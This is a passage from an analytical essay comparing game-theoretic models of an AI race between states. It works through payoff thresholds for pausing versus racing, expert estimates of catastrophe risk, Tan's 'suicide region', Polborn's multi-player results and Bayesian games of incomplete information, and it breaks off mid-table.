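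In the post's model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, and both get 0. A side that builds it and keeps control gets W, and the other side gets −W. With probability q the builder loses control, and then both get D, a large negative number. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected payoffs for one side are:

| Outcome | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 |
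| Races alone | (1 − q)W − q\|D\| |
| Both race | −q\|D\| |
| Pauses alone | −(1 − q)W − q\|D\| |

Mutual pausing is an equilibrium if racing alone is worth less than 0, which means that q|D| must exceed (1 − q)W. Adding qW to both sides gives q(W + |D|) > W, and so

q > W / (W + |D|).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/2, which is close to Ash's figure. If doom is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 1/10, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1/100. Ash's claim therefore depends on an unstated assumption that the end of human control would be no worse for a government than victory would be good.

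If W = 1 and |D| = 9, a 5 per cent chance of doom makes racing alone worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so a state would break a mutual pause. With a 20 per cent chance, racing alone is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so neither state would. In both cases, racing is still the best response to a rival that races, because the danger is the same whoever builds and racing gives a state an even chance of winning.

The threshold does not depend on the payoff for losing to a rival, even though the fear of losing is what most advocates of racing talk about. The threshold compares mutual pausing with racing while the rival pauses, and a state does not lose to its rival in either case. Fear of losing can make a state unwilling to trust a pause, but it cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

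A commenter on the post objected that the benefit of winning could exceed the harm of doom. A victor might control the resources of a large part of the universe, and a leader might hope to escape death from old age. If the benefit were 9 times the harm, the threshold would be 90 per cent. The commenter doubted that governments calculate this way, but the objection shows that the formula supports neither side without an estimate of that ratio.

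The author also accepted that if losing is less bad than winning is good, a low enough chance of doom produces deadlock, in which both sides would rather race than pause. With payoffs of 1 for winning, −0.5 for losing and −9 for doom, this happens when the chance of doom is below about 2.7 per cent.

### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead of the other and let a pausing state still win. Their model has five quantities:

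- The capability gap, Δ, is the lead of the frontrunner over the laggard. It combines computing power, research progress and economic size, and it is 0 when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, C, uses the value of a safe win as its unit. C = 3 means a loss three times as large as that gain.
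- Technological uncertainty, σ, controls how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning.
- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If a state that raced wins, the result is a catastrophe with probability 0.15.

When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half at parity. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^b, where b = (1 − s)/σ. At parity with σ = 0.1, b is 1.5 and the odds are about 4.5 to 1, so the racing state wins 82 per cent of the time. With σ = 0.2, b falls to 0.75 and the racing state wins 68 per cent of the time.

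Two thresholds follow for each state. At parity, they are:

- A state pauses against a pausing rival if C > W(1 − e^(−b)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.
- A state pauses even against a racing rival if C > sW(e^b − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.

With W = 1 and s = 0.85 the results are:

| | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races | Game when C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **σ = 0.1** | C above 1.59 | C above 8.86 | Stag hunt |
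| **σ = 0.2** | C above 0.76 | C above 2.16 | Harmony game |

The same catastrophe, three times as bad as winning is good, therefore leaves the states needing trust in one row and not in the other. The payoffs at C = 3 show how small the difference is:

| | Both pause | Races alone | Both race | Pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **σ = 0.1** | 0.500 | 0.327 | −0.025 | −0.185 |
| **σ = 0.2** | 0.500 | 0.272 | −0.025 | 0.015 |

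Only the last column changes sign. When racing gives a smaller advantage, a state that pauses alone has a better chance of winning safely, which is just enough to make pausing dominant.

Roussel and colleagues sort possible results into four "worlds". Safe Harmony is the harmony game, and Trust is the stag hunt. In Preemption, mutual racing is the only equilibrium. It includes the prisoner's dilemma, as well as cases where racing is the dominant strategy only for the laggard and the frontrunner races in response. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

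Subversion requires a sizeable lead. With σ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. It has little to gain from racing, so it pauses whatever the laggard does once C exceeds 1.35. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing against a pausing frontrunner, and will do so if C is below 3.56. At a cost of 3, the frontrunner therefore pauses and the laggard takes advantage by racing, whereas at parity the same cost gave a stag hunt and a harmony game.

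In the formulas, σ measures how little a lead or a burst of corner-cutting improves a state's chances of winning. A weak point is that Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether and when anyone can develop ASI, even though the two states' chances always add up to 1, so one of them always develops it. Doubts about whether ASI is possible are therefore not evidence that σ is 0.2 rather than 0.1.

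### Who has to race for the cost to fall due

A high enough cost of catastrophe, c, makes pausing dominant in the model by Roussel and colleagues, but no finite cost does so in RAND's table. With c = 1,000 and the other numbers unchanged, a state facing a racing rival gets −995.6 by pausing and −994 by racing. Racing is better by 1.6, as it was when c was 1.

A state whose rival is racing has to pay c in full whatever it does, so the cost drops out of the comparison. The LessWrong post has the same feature, since the chance of doom is q whether one side races or both do. (Only if doom were certain would the payoff from racing lose its edge.)

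Roussel and colleagues tie the danger to the winner's safety level instead. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one of them pauses, it may still win, and then its system is safe. At parity, a pause by one state lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12.3 per cent when σ = 0.1 and to 10.2 per cent when σ = 0.2. This reduction matters little if C is small, but if C is large enough, it outweighs the pausing state's lower chance of winning.

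Small changes to the other two models have the same effect. Abraham and colleagues mention that the danger might grow if both states accelerated instead of one. Suppose one accelerating state imposes a cost of 3 on both, as in the stag hunt above, and two impose a cost of 5. Mutual racing is then worth 1 to each state, while pausing alone is worth 1.4, so pausing is dominant. If the costs were 1 and 3 instead, racing alone would be worth 6.6, pausing alone 3.4 and mutual racing 3, which is a game of chicken.

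The LessWrong poster similarly conceded, in a reply to a reader, that harmony becomes possible if the loser's AI can also cause doom. Suppose the loser's AI is as likely to do so as the winner's, and the two risks are independent. A second racer then nearly doubles a small risk. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma still ends at q = 10 per cent, but the stag hunt, which ran from 10 to 100 per cent in the original model, now ends at 11.1 per cent. Above that, pausing is dominant.

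To decide whether to pause even if its rival raced, a government would need to know whether a second reckless project adds to the danger. Surveys that collect only estimates of the overall chance of catastrophe do not provide this information.

### Where the 15 per cent comes from

Roussel and colleagues call their 15 per cent risk "empirically grounded" and cite surveys of experts to support it. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction is around 5 per cent, and between 38 and 51.4 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes. In an older survey, the estimated chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31 per cent. Roussel and colleagues also warn that these studies carry significant uncertainty.

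There is no way to calculate 15 from these figures. The 38 per cent is a share of people, not a probability of disaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that the outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. The average estimate could therefore be anywhere from about 4 to 44 per cent, depending on how far above or below 10 per cent each person's answer was.

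The 31 per cent comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Its questionnaire went to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, long before today's systems existed. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers of the larger 2023 survey used four different questions to ask about outcomes similar to extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent for three of the questions and 10 per cent for the other.

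*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2 per cent for 1,321 researchers who answered one of the 2023 questions, which is a better defence of 15 per cent than the one Roussel and colleagues give. However, the median was only 5 per cent, so the mean depends heavily on the minority with very high estimates.

A harder problem is that the researchers estimated the overall chance of catastrophe, while the model requires the chance if the winner has raced and sets it at zero if the winner has paused. A researcher whose overall estimate is 5 per cent may believe that racing brings a 20 per cent risk but that states will probably not race, or that the risk is 5 per cent whatever states do. Only the first belief gives a state a safety reason to pause.

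Nor can one simply put another number in place of 15 per cent and keep the rest of the model fixed. The same quantity, 1 − s, also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and the states level, the thresholds are:

| Risk if the winner raced | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | C above 2.93 | C above 5.16 |
| 15% | C above 1.59 | C above 8.86 |
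| 30% | C above 0.58 | C above 21.27 |

A greater risk makes mutual pausing easier to sustain. But it also makes a harmony game harder to reach, because in this model a riskier race is also faster, so a state that pauses alone falls further behind. With C = 6, the states are in a harmony game if the risk is 5 per cent and in a stag hunt if it is 15 per cent.

### How far the estimates spread

Experts' estimates of the probability differ by far more than the margins that separate these games. In Kauk's comparison, the middle 90 per cent of the researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about a narrower outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at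 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

This is closer to the right input for the models, because the forecasters gave separate answers for slow and rapid progress. It still doesn't compare pausing with racing, since progress could be rapid with careful developers or slow with careless ones.

Prominent individuals' estimates are even further apart. The highest in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is 99.99 per cent, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the low end, Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, estimates 10 to 20 per cent but said that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Some of these people count only extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

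Asking an AI system does not help. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect human writing, including published surveys, so their agreement is not evidence that the true figure is near 10 per cent.

The columns below use the threshold from the LessWrong post with the median, mean and 95th percentile of the 2023 answers to show how their spread affects the result.

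| Doom compared with winning | Threshold | q = 5% | q = 16% | q = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As bad as winning is good** | 50% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| **9 times as bad** | 10% | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| **99 times as bad** | 1% | Stag hunt | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

The bottom row is the most useful. Anyone confident that a government regards catastrophe as at least 99 times as bad as winning is good can ignore most of the disagreement over probabilities, since only estimates below 1 per cent would make racing dominant. But the ratio is hard to establish, and none of these surveys asked governments how many victories they would give up to avoid one catastrophe.

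Roussel and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the perceived cost is rising. They cite open letters by researchers, a 2023 poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. This evidence suggests that officials take the danger more seriously than before, but it doesn't show whether C is 0.5, 1.59 or 9, or even that C is what changed. People may worry more because they think a catastrophe has become more likely, whereas the model fixes the probability at 15 per cent and treats any change of opinion as a change in cost. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

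### What being first is worth

The benefit of being first is as uncertain as the cost of catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year to the whole world. But the game depends on A − B, the difference between the payoffs for being first and being second, which could be small even if the total is enormous. If the second state could copy enough to raise its payoff from 2 to 6, the dividing line would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, and a cost of 1 would produce a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. If being second were better, because a follower could learn from the leader's mistakes and spending, pausing would be dominant at any positive cost. Abraham and colleagues list such a second-mover advantage among the possibilities they left out.

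Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", partly because China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026) replies in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts this more than he shows it. Anyone who calls a lead decisive should be able to say which capability it concerns, how long it would last and whether the other side could counter it. Drones also need factories, minerals and energy, which a better model does not supply. Bauschard still agrees that the United States needs to keep pace with China.

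The economist Jason Furman doubts that the race has a finish line. In an interview with Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, he said that the United States and China would keep learning from and copying each other, and that most users could manage with something well short of the best model. He made an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second best "just may not work". Governments are most likely to see the contest as a race in those fields, so W could be close to 1 for the officials who decide even if it is small for the economy as a whole.

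Sytsma (2026), in the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, examines when an early lead in AGI would last by simulating a leading and a following economy under thousands of combinations of assumptions about technology, deployment and hardware. In some simulations, imitation and the difficulty of expanding quickly erode the lead. In others, the leader's use of AI yields data and profits that help it build better AI, and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. Both results appear across wide ranges of assumptions, so the study gives no reason to treat either as the default. Because the simulations assume that AGI works reliably and stays under control, they can help estimate the value of a lead but not the cost of a catastrophe.

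Governments can also race because of a false belief about the prize. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when the states are level, σ = 0.1 and C = 1, racing is dominant if W is above about 0.77, and mutual pausing is an equilibrium if W is below that. Two governments could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma if they expected the leader's gains to compound, but could sustain a pause if they expected the loser to keep a quarter of the value of winning.

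## How the assumed rules change the answer

In each model compared so far, two states choose once, simultaneously, and a mutual pause is stable if the catastrophe is severe enough. That result depends on those rules as well as on the payoffs. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) describes a race in which either state can deploy AGI first, and concludes that the prospect of catastrophe, however large, would not deter them.

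### A race to deploy first

Tan calls the state that deploys AGI first the leader and the other state the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of an AGI system that works as intended.
- I is what the leader spends on deploying it.
- π is the probability that the system is safe. (It has nothing to do with the number 3.14.)
- S is the follower's share of V if the system is safe.
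- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each state if the system is not safe.

| | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| **Leader** | (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I |
| **Follower** | SπV − (1 − π)D |

Both formulas contain −(1 − π)D, because a catastrophe harms the follower as much as the leader. A state deciding whether it would rather lead or follow subtracts one payoff from the other, and this term disappears. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Leading is better than following if V is above the preemption threshold:

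I / ((1 − 2S)π)

A state could also ask whether deploying is worth anything at all, which means comparing the leader's payoff with 0. D then stays in the calculation, and V has to be above the survival threshold:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose I = 1, π = 0.5 and the winner takes everything, so that S = 0.

| | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **D = 10** | 2 | 12 |
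| **D = 100** | 2 | 102 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If D = 10 and V = 6, for example, the leader's expected payoff is 3 − 5 − 1 = −3 and the follower's is −5. A state that must be either leader or follower will therefore deploy, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not deter it. The suicide region would only widen, because deploying would have a negative expected payoff at more values of V.

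In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan attributes the race to the fear of losing sovereignty, which both governments would consider worse than the risk of catastrophe. The formulas don't include this fear, since a follower that loses to a safe system gets 0 when S = 0. Including it would strengthen Tan's argument. If losing also reduced the follower's payoff by 2, the preemption threshold would fall from 2 to 0, and a state would deploy a system of any value to avoid coming second.

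### The saviour premium

The cancellation requires the system to be equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it. Tan also considers a state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Call its estimates of the two probabilities π_self and π_rival. With S = 0, the state prefers leading to following by

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, the value a state places on keeping a more dangerous system from being first. If the state gives its own system a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 50 per cent, the premium is 1 when D = 10, which already covers the cost of deployment. When D = 100, the premium is 10, and the state would rather deploy a worthless system than let its rival go first. A larger catastrophe now speeds up the race, and the governments most worried about it have the most reason to hurry. Both states can reason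 this way at once, even though at least one must be wrong that its own system is safer.

Tan finds the same reasoning among the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each justified taking part in the race partly by pointing to the shortcomings of whoever might win it instead.

The premium can also be negative. A state that gives its own system a 40 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 50 per cent will deploy first only if V is above 5 when D = 10, or above 27.5 when D = 100. Tan's claim that the size of D makes no difference therefore holds only if a state considers the two systems exactly equally safe. Otherwise, a larger D can push the state towards or away from deploying first. Because D is supposed to be enormous, even a small difference in safety matters. When D = 100, a difference of one percentage point has as much effect as the whole cost of deployment.

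### What happens if both states wait

Tan's follower waits and suffers the catastrophe anyway, because its rival has deployed. The formulas have no payoff for a world in which nobody deploys. Suppose that each state gets 0 in that case, and that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being the leader. With D = 10 and V = 6, the table is:

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −5, −3 |
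| **A deploys** | −3, −5 | −4, −4 |

This is a stag hunt. If B deploys, A does better to deploy as well (−4 rather than −5), as Tan says. But if B waits, A does better to wait (0 rather than −3), so mutual waiting is an equilibrium too. The same is true throughout the suicide region. Other values of V produce the other games:

| | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmony game** | V below 2 | V below 2 |
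| **Stag hunt** | V from 2 to 12 | V from 2 to 102 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | V from 12 to 22 | V from 102 to 202 |
| **Deadlock** | V above 22 | V above 202 |

If V = 14, increasing D from 10 to 100 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A worse catastrophe makes restraint possible here, as it does in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues. In RAND's table, the shared cost c drops out once the rival is certain to race, which is Tan's cancellation effect. The two models therefore agree on how a catastrophe affects a state when its rival races and when its rival holds back.

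Tan explains the difference in much the same way. In RAND's model, the states are deciding whether to start a race, whereas Tan assumes that one is under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. That may be a fair description of the United States and China, but it assumes what the rival will do, which equilibrium analysis is meant to determine. Someone who takes the rival's deployment as given can show that mutual deployment is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one.

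This affects Tan's prediction about "warning shots", limited AI disasters that might frighten governments into cooperating. Tan expects them to fail because they only raise the estimate of D, which cancels out. But if V = 14, a disaster that persuaded both governments that D was 100 rather than 10 would make a mutual pause stable, provided each government believed the other had also raised its estimate.

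Timing provides a better reason to treat the rival's deployment as certain. Tan describes a continuous-time game, but both thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, so changes in V over the years do not affect them. However, Tan draws on older models of technology adoption, including one by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole from 1985, in which competition brings adoption forward until leading is worth no more than following. Suppose D = 10 and V rises by 1 every year. When V reaches 13, deploying is worth 0.5, so a state would deploy even if its rival were willing to wait forever. The rival can foresee this and would rather deploy a year earlier, for a payoff of 0, than follow and get −5. The first state can foresee that too and would rather deploy a year before its rival, for −0.5. The same reasoning continues back to V = 2, where leading and following are both worth −5.

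If V were going to level off at 11, neither state would ever want to deploy against a waiting rival, so the reasoning could not begin. Whether restraint can last today therefore depends on whether governments expect deployment to become worth the risk later. Progress in safety research could weaken that restraint. In Tan's model, the probability that a system is safe rises with the time spent on research. If it rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the survival threshold would fall from 12 to about 2.2, and a system worth 6 would justify the risk. Two states that foresaw this could each be tempted to deploy before the research was finished.

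Voluntary pauses leave the payoffs unchanged, so Tan doubts they would work and proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is a treaty guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize. To close the suicide region, the share would have to be about 45 per cent of V when D = 10 and 49.5 per cent when D = 100, so the states would have to split the prize almost equally. The second is a bond of 2D, which the leader would post in advance and forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the losses from global ruin and suggests smaller bonds aimed at survivable disasters. Sovereign states also have no higher authority that could collect a forfeited bond.

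If V will stay inside the suicide region, Tan is too pessimistic about pauses, because each state would keep pausing as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Tan accepts something close to this. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could again ask whether deployment was worth the risk, and D would count again. If V is expected to rise past the survival threshold, a pause does need more than trust to last.

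### Taking turns and playing again

Changing the order of moves can remove an equilibrium even if the payoffs stay the same. Suppose that in the table with V = 6, A must make an irrevocable choice first and B sees it before choosing. If A waits, B will wait too, since 0 is better than −3. A can predict this, so it waits, and mutual deployment is no longer a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, as in Zagare's example of two nuclear states, the order would make no difference.

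This works because A cannot change its mind. In Tan's race, a state that waits today can still deploy tomorrow, so its rival learns very little from its waiting.

States can sustain a pause even in a prisoner's dilemma if the game is repeated. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a series of rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, which ends the game. If it doesn't, the states choose again. One strategy Abraham and colleagues study is the grim trigger, in which both states pause until one of them races and then race in every later round.

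In the earlier RAND example with c = 1, a state got 6 if both paused, 6.6 if it raced alone and 5 if both raced, which made a single round a prisoner's dilemma. If the game lasts several rounds, a state that breaks the pause can expect 6.6 if AGI arrives in that round, but only 5 if it doesn't, because its rival then starts racing too. Leaving aside payoffs in the meantime, breaking the pause is better than keeping it only if AGI is more than 62.5 per cent likely to arrive before the rival responds. A round here is the time a rival needs to notice and react, so the same payoffs could support a pause between states that watch each other closely but not between states that take years to find out.

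The threat also requires uncertainty about when the game will end. If both states knew which round was the last, they would race in it, since no later punishment could follow. Racing in the round before would then bring no added punishment, so they would race in that round too, and so on back to the first.

Earnings before AGI arrives can make a pause more or less stable. Suppose c = 3, which made the single-round game a stag hunt. Each state gets 6 if both pause, and a state that races alone gets 4.6. Suppose also that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, so that an average of nine rounds pass without it, and that each state must commit to one pace for the whole game. If a lone racer earns 0.2 more in each of those nine rounds than it would by pausing, because faster development also brings better ordinary products, it gains 1.8 in total. That exceeds the 1.4 it loses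 when AGI arrives, so the mutual pause is no longer an equilibrium. If pausing earned more in those rounds instead, even a prisoner's dilemma could become a game with a stable pause.

Repetition has the opposite effect in Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND. Root starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each state to sabotage the other. Root then adds further features:

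1. AGI breakthroughs may produce destabilising "wonder weapons".
2. The states play repeatedly.
3. Either state may strike preemptively.
4. Risks of misuse, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation build up over time.

Each of the first three additions strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Only the accumulating risks have the opposite effect, by creating conditions in which the two states might cooperate on nonproliferation.

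The disagreement about repetition may arise because Root adds repetition after the wonder weapons. A grim trigger deters cheating only if the victim can still punish the cheat. In the example with c = 1, suppose that one round of racing gave a state a lead so large that its rival's response could no longer hurt it. The state would then expect 6.6 from cheating whether or not AGI arrived at once, and the pause would collapse. An analyst who says that rivals will learn to cooperate through repeated encounters is assuming that no single round can settle the contest.

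If the game unfolds over time, waiting can also be valuable because safety work can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances steadily but more slowly than that maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the firms are level, they pause when only a little above the threshold and race when far above it.

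Firms race where the danger is greatest because a firm far above the threshold would have to pause for a long time before it was safe. If safety advances by half a unit a year, a firm one unit above the threshold needs two years and a firm five units above needs ten. Each further step also raises the risk by no more than the last one did, and perhaps by less, so it adds little to a danger that is already large. Two pairs of firms with identical payoffs can therefore behave differently just because one pair got further above the threshold before considering a pause. Faster safety progress doesn't solve the problem completely, because an equilibrium in which the firms race still exists even when safety advances almost as fast as their top speed.

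According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that low risk sustains perpetual racing between the two firms in their model, while high risk rules it out. Tan's result is nearly the reverse because the two models have different rules. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce the danger to itself by slowing down, whereas Tan's follower cannot.

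### A danger threshold that nobody knows

The physicists of the Manhattan Project worried in 1942 that an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction in the air or the oceans and end life on earth. Whether this could happen was a fixed fact of physics, but they didn't know the answer. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly decided to go on when calculations put the chance at slightly less than three in a million. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model of the explosion.

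Polborn's own model works the same way. Each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. A certain level of looseness triggers a catastrophe for everyone, but the players know only a probability distribution over that level. If no catastrophe happens, they compete for a prize, and looser restrictions give a player stronger technology and a better chance of winning. A catastrophe is worth −1 to each player, losing is worth 0, and winning is worth v, which can differ between players.

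Only the loosest restrictions determine whether the catastrophe happens. A player that is stricter than a rival can therefore improve its chance of winning, without adding any danger, by relaxing its restrictions to the rival's level. Every player reasons like this, so in any equilibrium without randomisation they all choose the same level, even if some care far more about safety than others.

Whether a level can last depends on the player with the highest v, the most reckless one, who would always be the first to go beyond it. If this player is content to stay at a level, so is everyone else.

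Suppose two players each have v = 0.1, meaning they consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. Suppose also that risk rises in proportion to looseness, and that a player whose restrictions are 10 per cent looser than its rival's wins 57 per cent of the time. The chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is then 6.7 per cent. If v rises to 0.5 for one player, that chance rises to 23.1 per cent, so the other player accepts more than three times the risk even though its preferences haven't changed.

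Diplomacy in such a world would have to focus on the more reckless government. Persuading the more cautious one to worry more about catastrophe would achieve nothing, because it is only matching its rival. This conclusion depends on the rule that one level of looseness is dangerous for everyone. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the danger comes from the winner's own system, so a cautious state can lower the risk by pausing alone.

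Polborn's model also has many equilibria. In this example, any level of restriction looser than the safest equilibrium is an equilibrium, including no restrictions at all, because no player gains by being stricter alone. Polborn notes that if the players chose one after another, only the safest equilibrium would remain, much as taking turns removed the bad equilibrium from the stag hunt above.

### More than two players

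A single developer in Polborn's model would take no risk, since it would win the prize anyway. Adding a second developer creates the danger, but adding a third and a fourth reduces it. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, calculated from Polborn's formula with v = 0.1 for every player. The columns differ in how often a player would beat a single rival whose restrictions were 10 per cent tighter.

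| Players | Wins 57% of the time | Wins 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

With more rivals, a slight loosening of restrictions is less likely to decide whether a player wins, while the harm that player would suffer in a catastrophe doesn't depend on how many others suffer it. The result holds only if no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe. The differences between the columns are much larger than those between the rows. When a small advantage almost guarantees victory, two players who both fear catastrophe ten times as much as they want to win still face a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe.

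*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Polborn's 2025 model about the number of competitors. It models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, spending shifts from safety to speed, so AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. In the 2025 model, the players had no budget to divide, because loosening a restriction had no direct cost, and they wanted a stronger technology than their rivals' rather than an earlier one. Polborn had noted a related difference from the older race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the first team to succeed ends the race and only its own precautions matter.

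Anyone who claims that a third AI power would make the race safer or more dangerous therefore has to say what the players are competing over. If they are racing to be first and every dollar spent on safety slows them down, the 2026 model fits better. If several systems will exist side by side and the most powerful will dominate, the 2025 model fits better. Neither model was built specifically for governments, and neither neatly fits a contest between two states that each contain several competing companies.

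The 2026 model also has a version of Tan's suicide region that depends on the number of firms. Each firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

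The effect of extra resources on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the same critical number of competitors. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few competitors it can also make AGI safer, because the firms use part of the extra resources for precautions. In that case, a limit on computing power could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. In the same analysis, a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by committing to a slower and safer path, if they believe the commitment.

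## What each state knows about the other

In most of the models above, each state knows how much its rival fears a catastrophe and how good its rival's technology is. Governments conceal much of this from one another. The game can still be well defined if each state assigns probabilities to its rivals' possible types. Harsanyi developed this method in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967).

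### Ignorance as a lottery

When states A and B don't know each other's payoffs, A's best choice depends on what it believes about B's payoffs. But B's choice depends on what B believes about A's payoffs, so A has to guess at that too, then at what B thinks A believes about B, and so on without end. According to the lecture notes *Games and Information*, game theory "ground to a halt" at this problem until the US government financed the studies that led to Harsanyi's papers.

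Harsanyi replaced the chain with an imaginary lottery that assigns each player its type before the game starts. The type can include the player's payoffs, its resources and how much it knows about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but everyone knows the odds of the lottery. Poker players similarly can't see each other's cards but know what is in the deck. A strategy now specifies what each type of a player would do, and a Bayesian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game.

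Suppose A has the stag hunt payoffs used earlier: 4 if both states pause, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if it pauses alone. B is either cautious or reckless. A cautious B fears catastrophe and has the same payoffs as A. A reckless B doesn't fear it and has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so it races whatever A does. B knows its own type and A's payoffs, while A knows only that B is cautious with probability p.

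If a cautious B would pause, A's expected payoffs are:

- Pausing: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- Racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Pausing is better if p is above 1/2. In that case there is an equilibrium in which A and a cautious B both pause, and only a reckless B races. If p is below 1/2, A races, and a cautious B races too because it can predict this. (Even when p is above 1/2, there is a second equilibrium in which everyone races, as in an ordinary stag hunt.)

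Pausing is A's better choice only if A is sure enough that B is cautious, and that threshold depends on the payoffs. If pausing alone were worth −6 instead of 1, A would have to be more than 89 per cent sure. If mutual pausing were worth 11 instead of 4, anything above 11 per cent would be enough.

### When both sides are unsure

A small chance of recklessness can do more damage when each state knows its own preferences but not the other's. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) describes an arms race in which each side almost certainly likes mutual restraint best but would arm if it expected the other to. Each side also has a small chance of preferring to arm whatever the other does.

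The invented figures below show how fear can spread in this kind of game. Each state belongs to one of five groups, which differ in how confident a state must be before it pauses.

| Chance that a state is in this group | Pauses only if its rival is at least this likely to pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | Never pauses |
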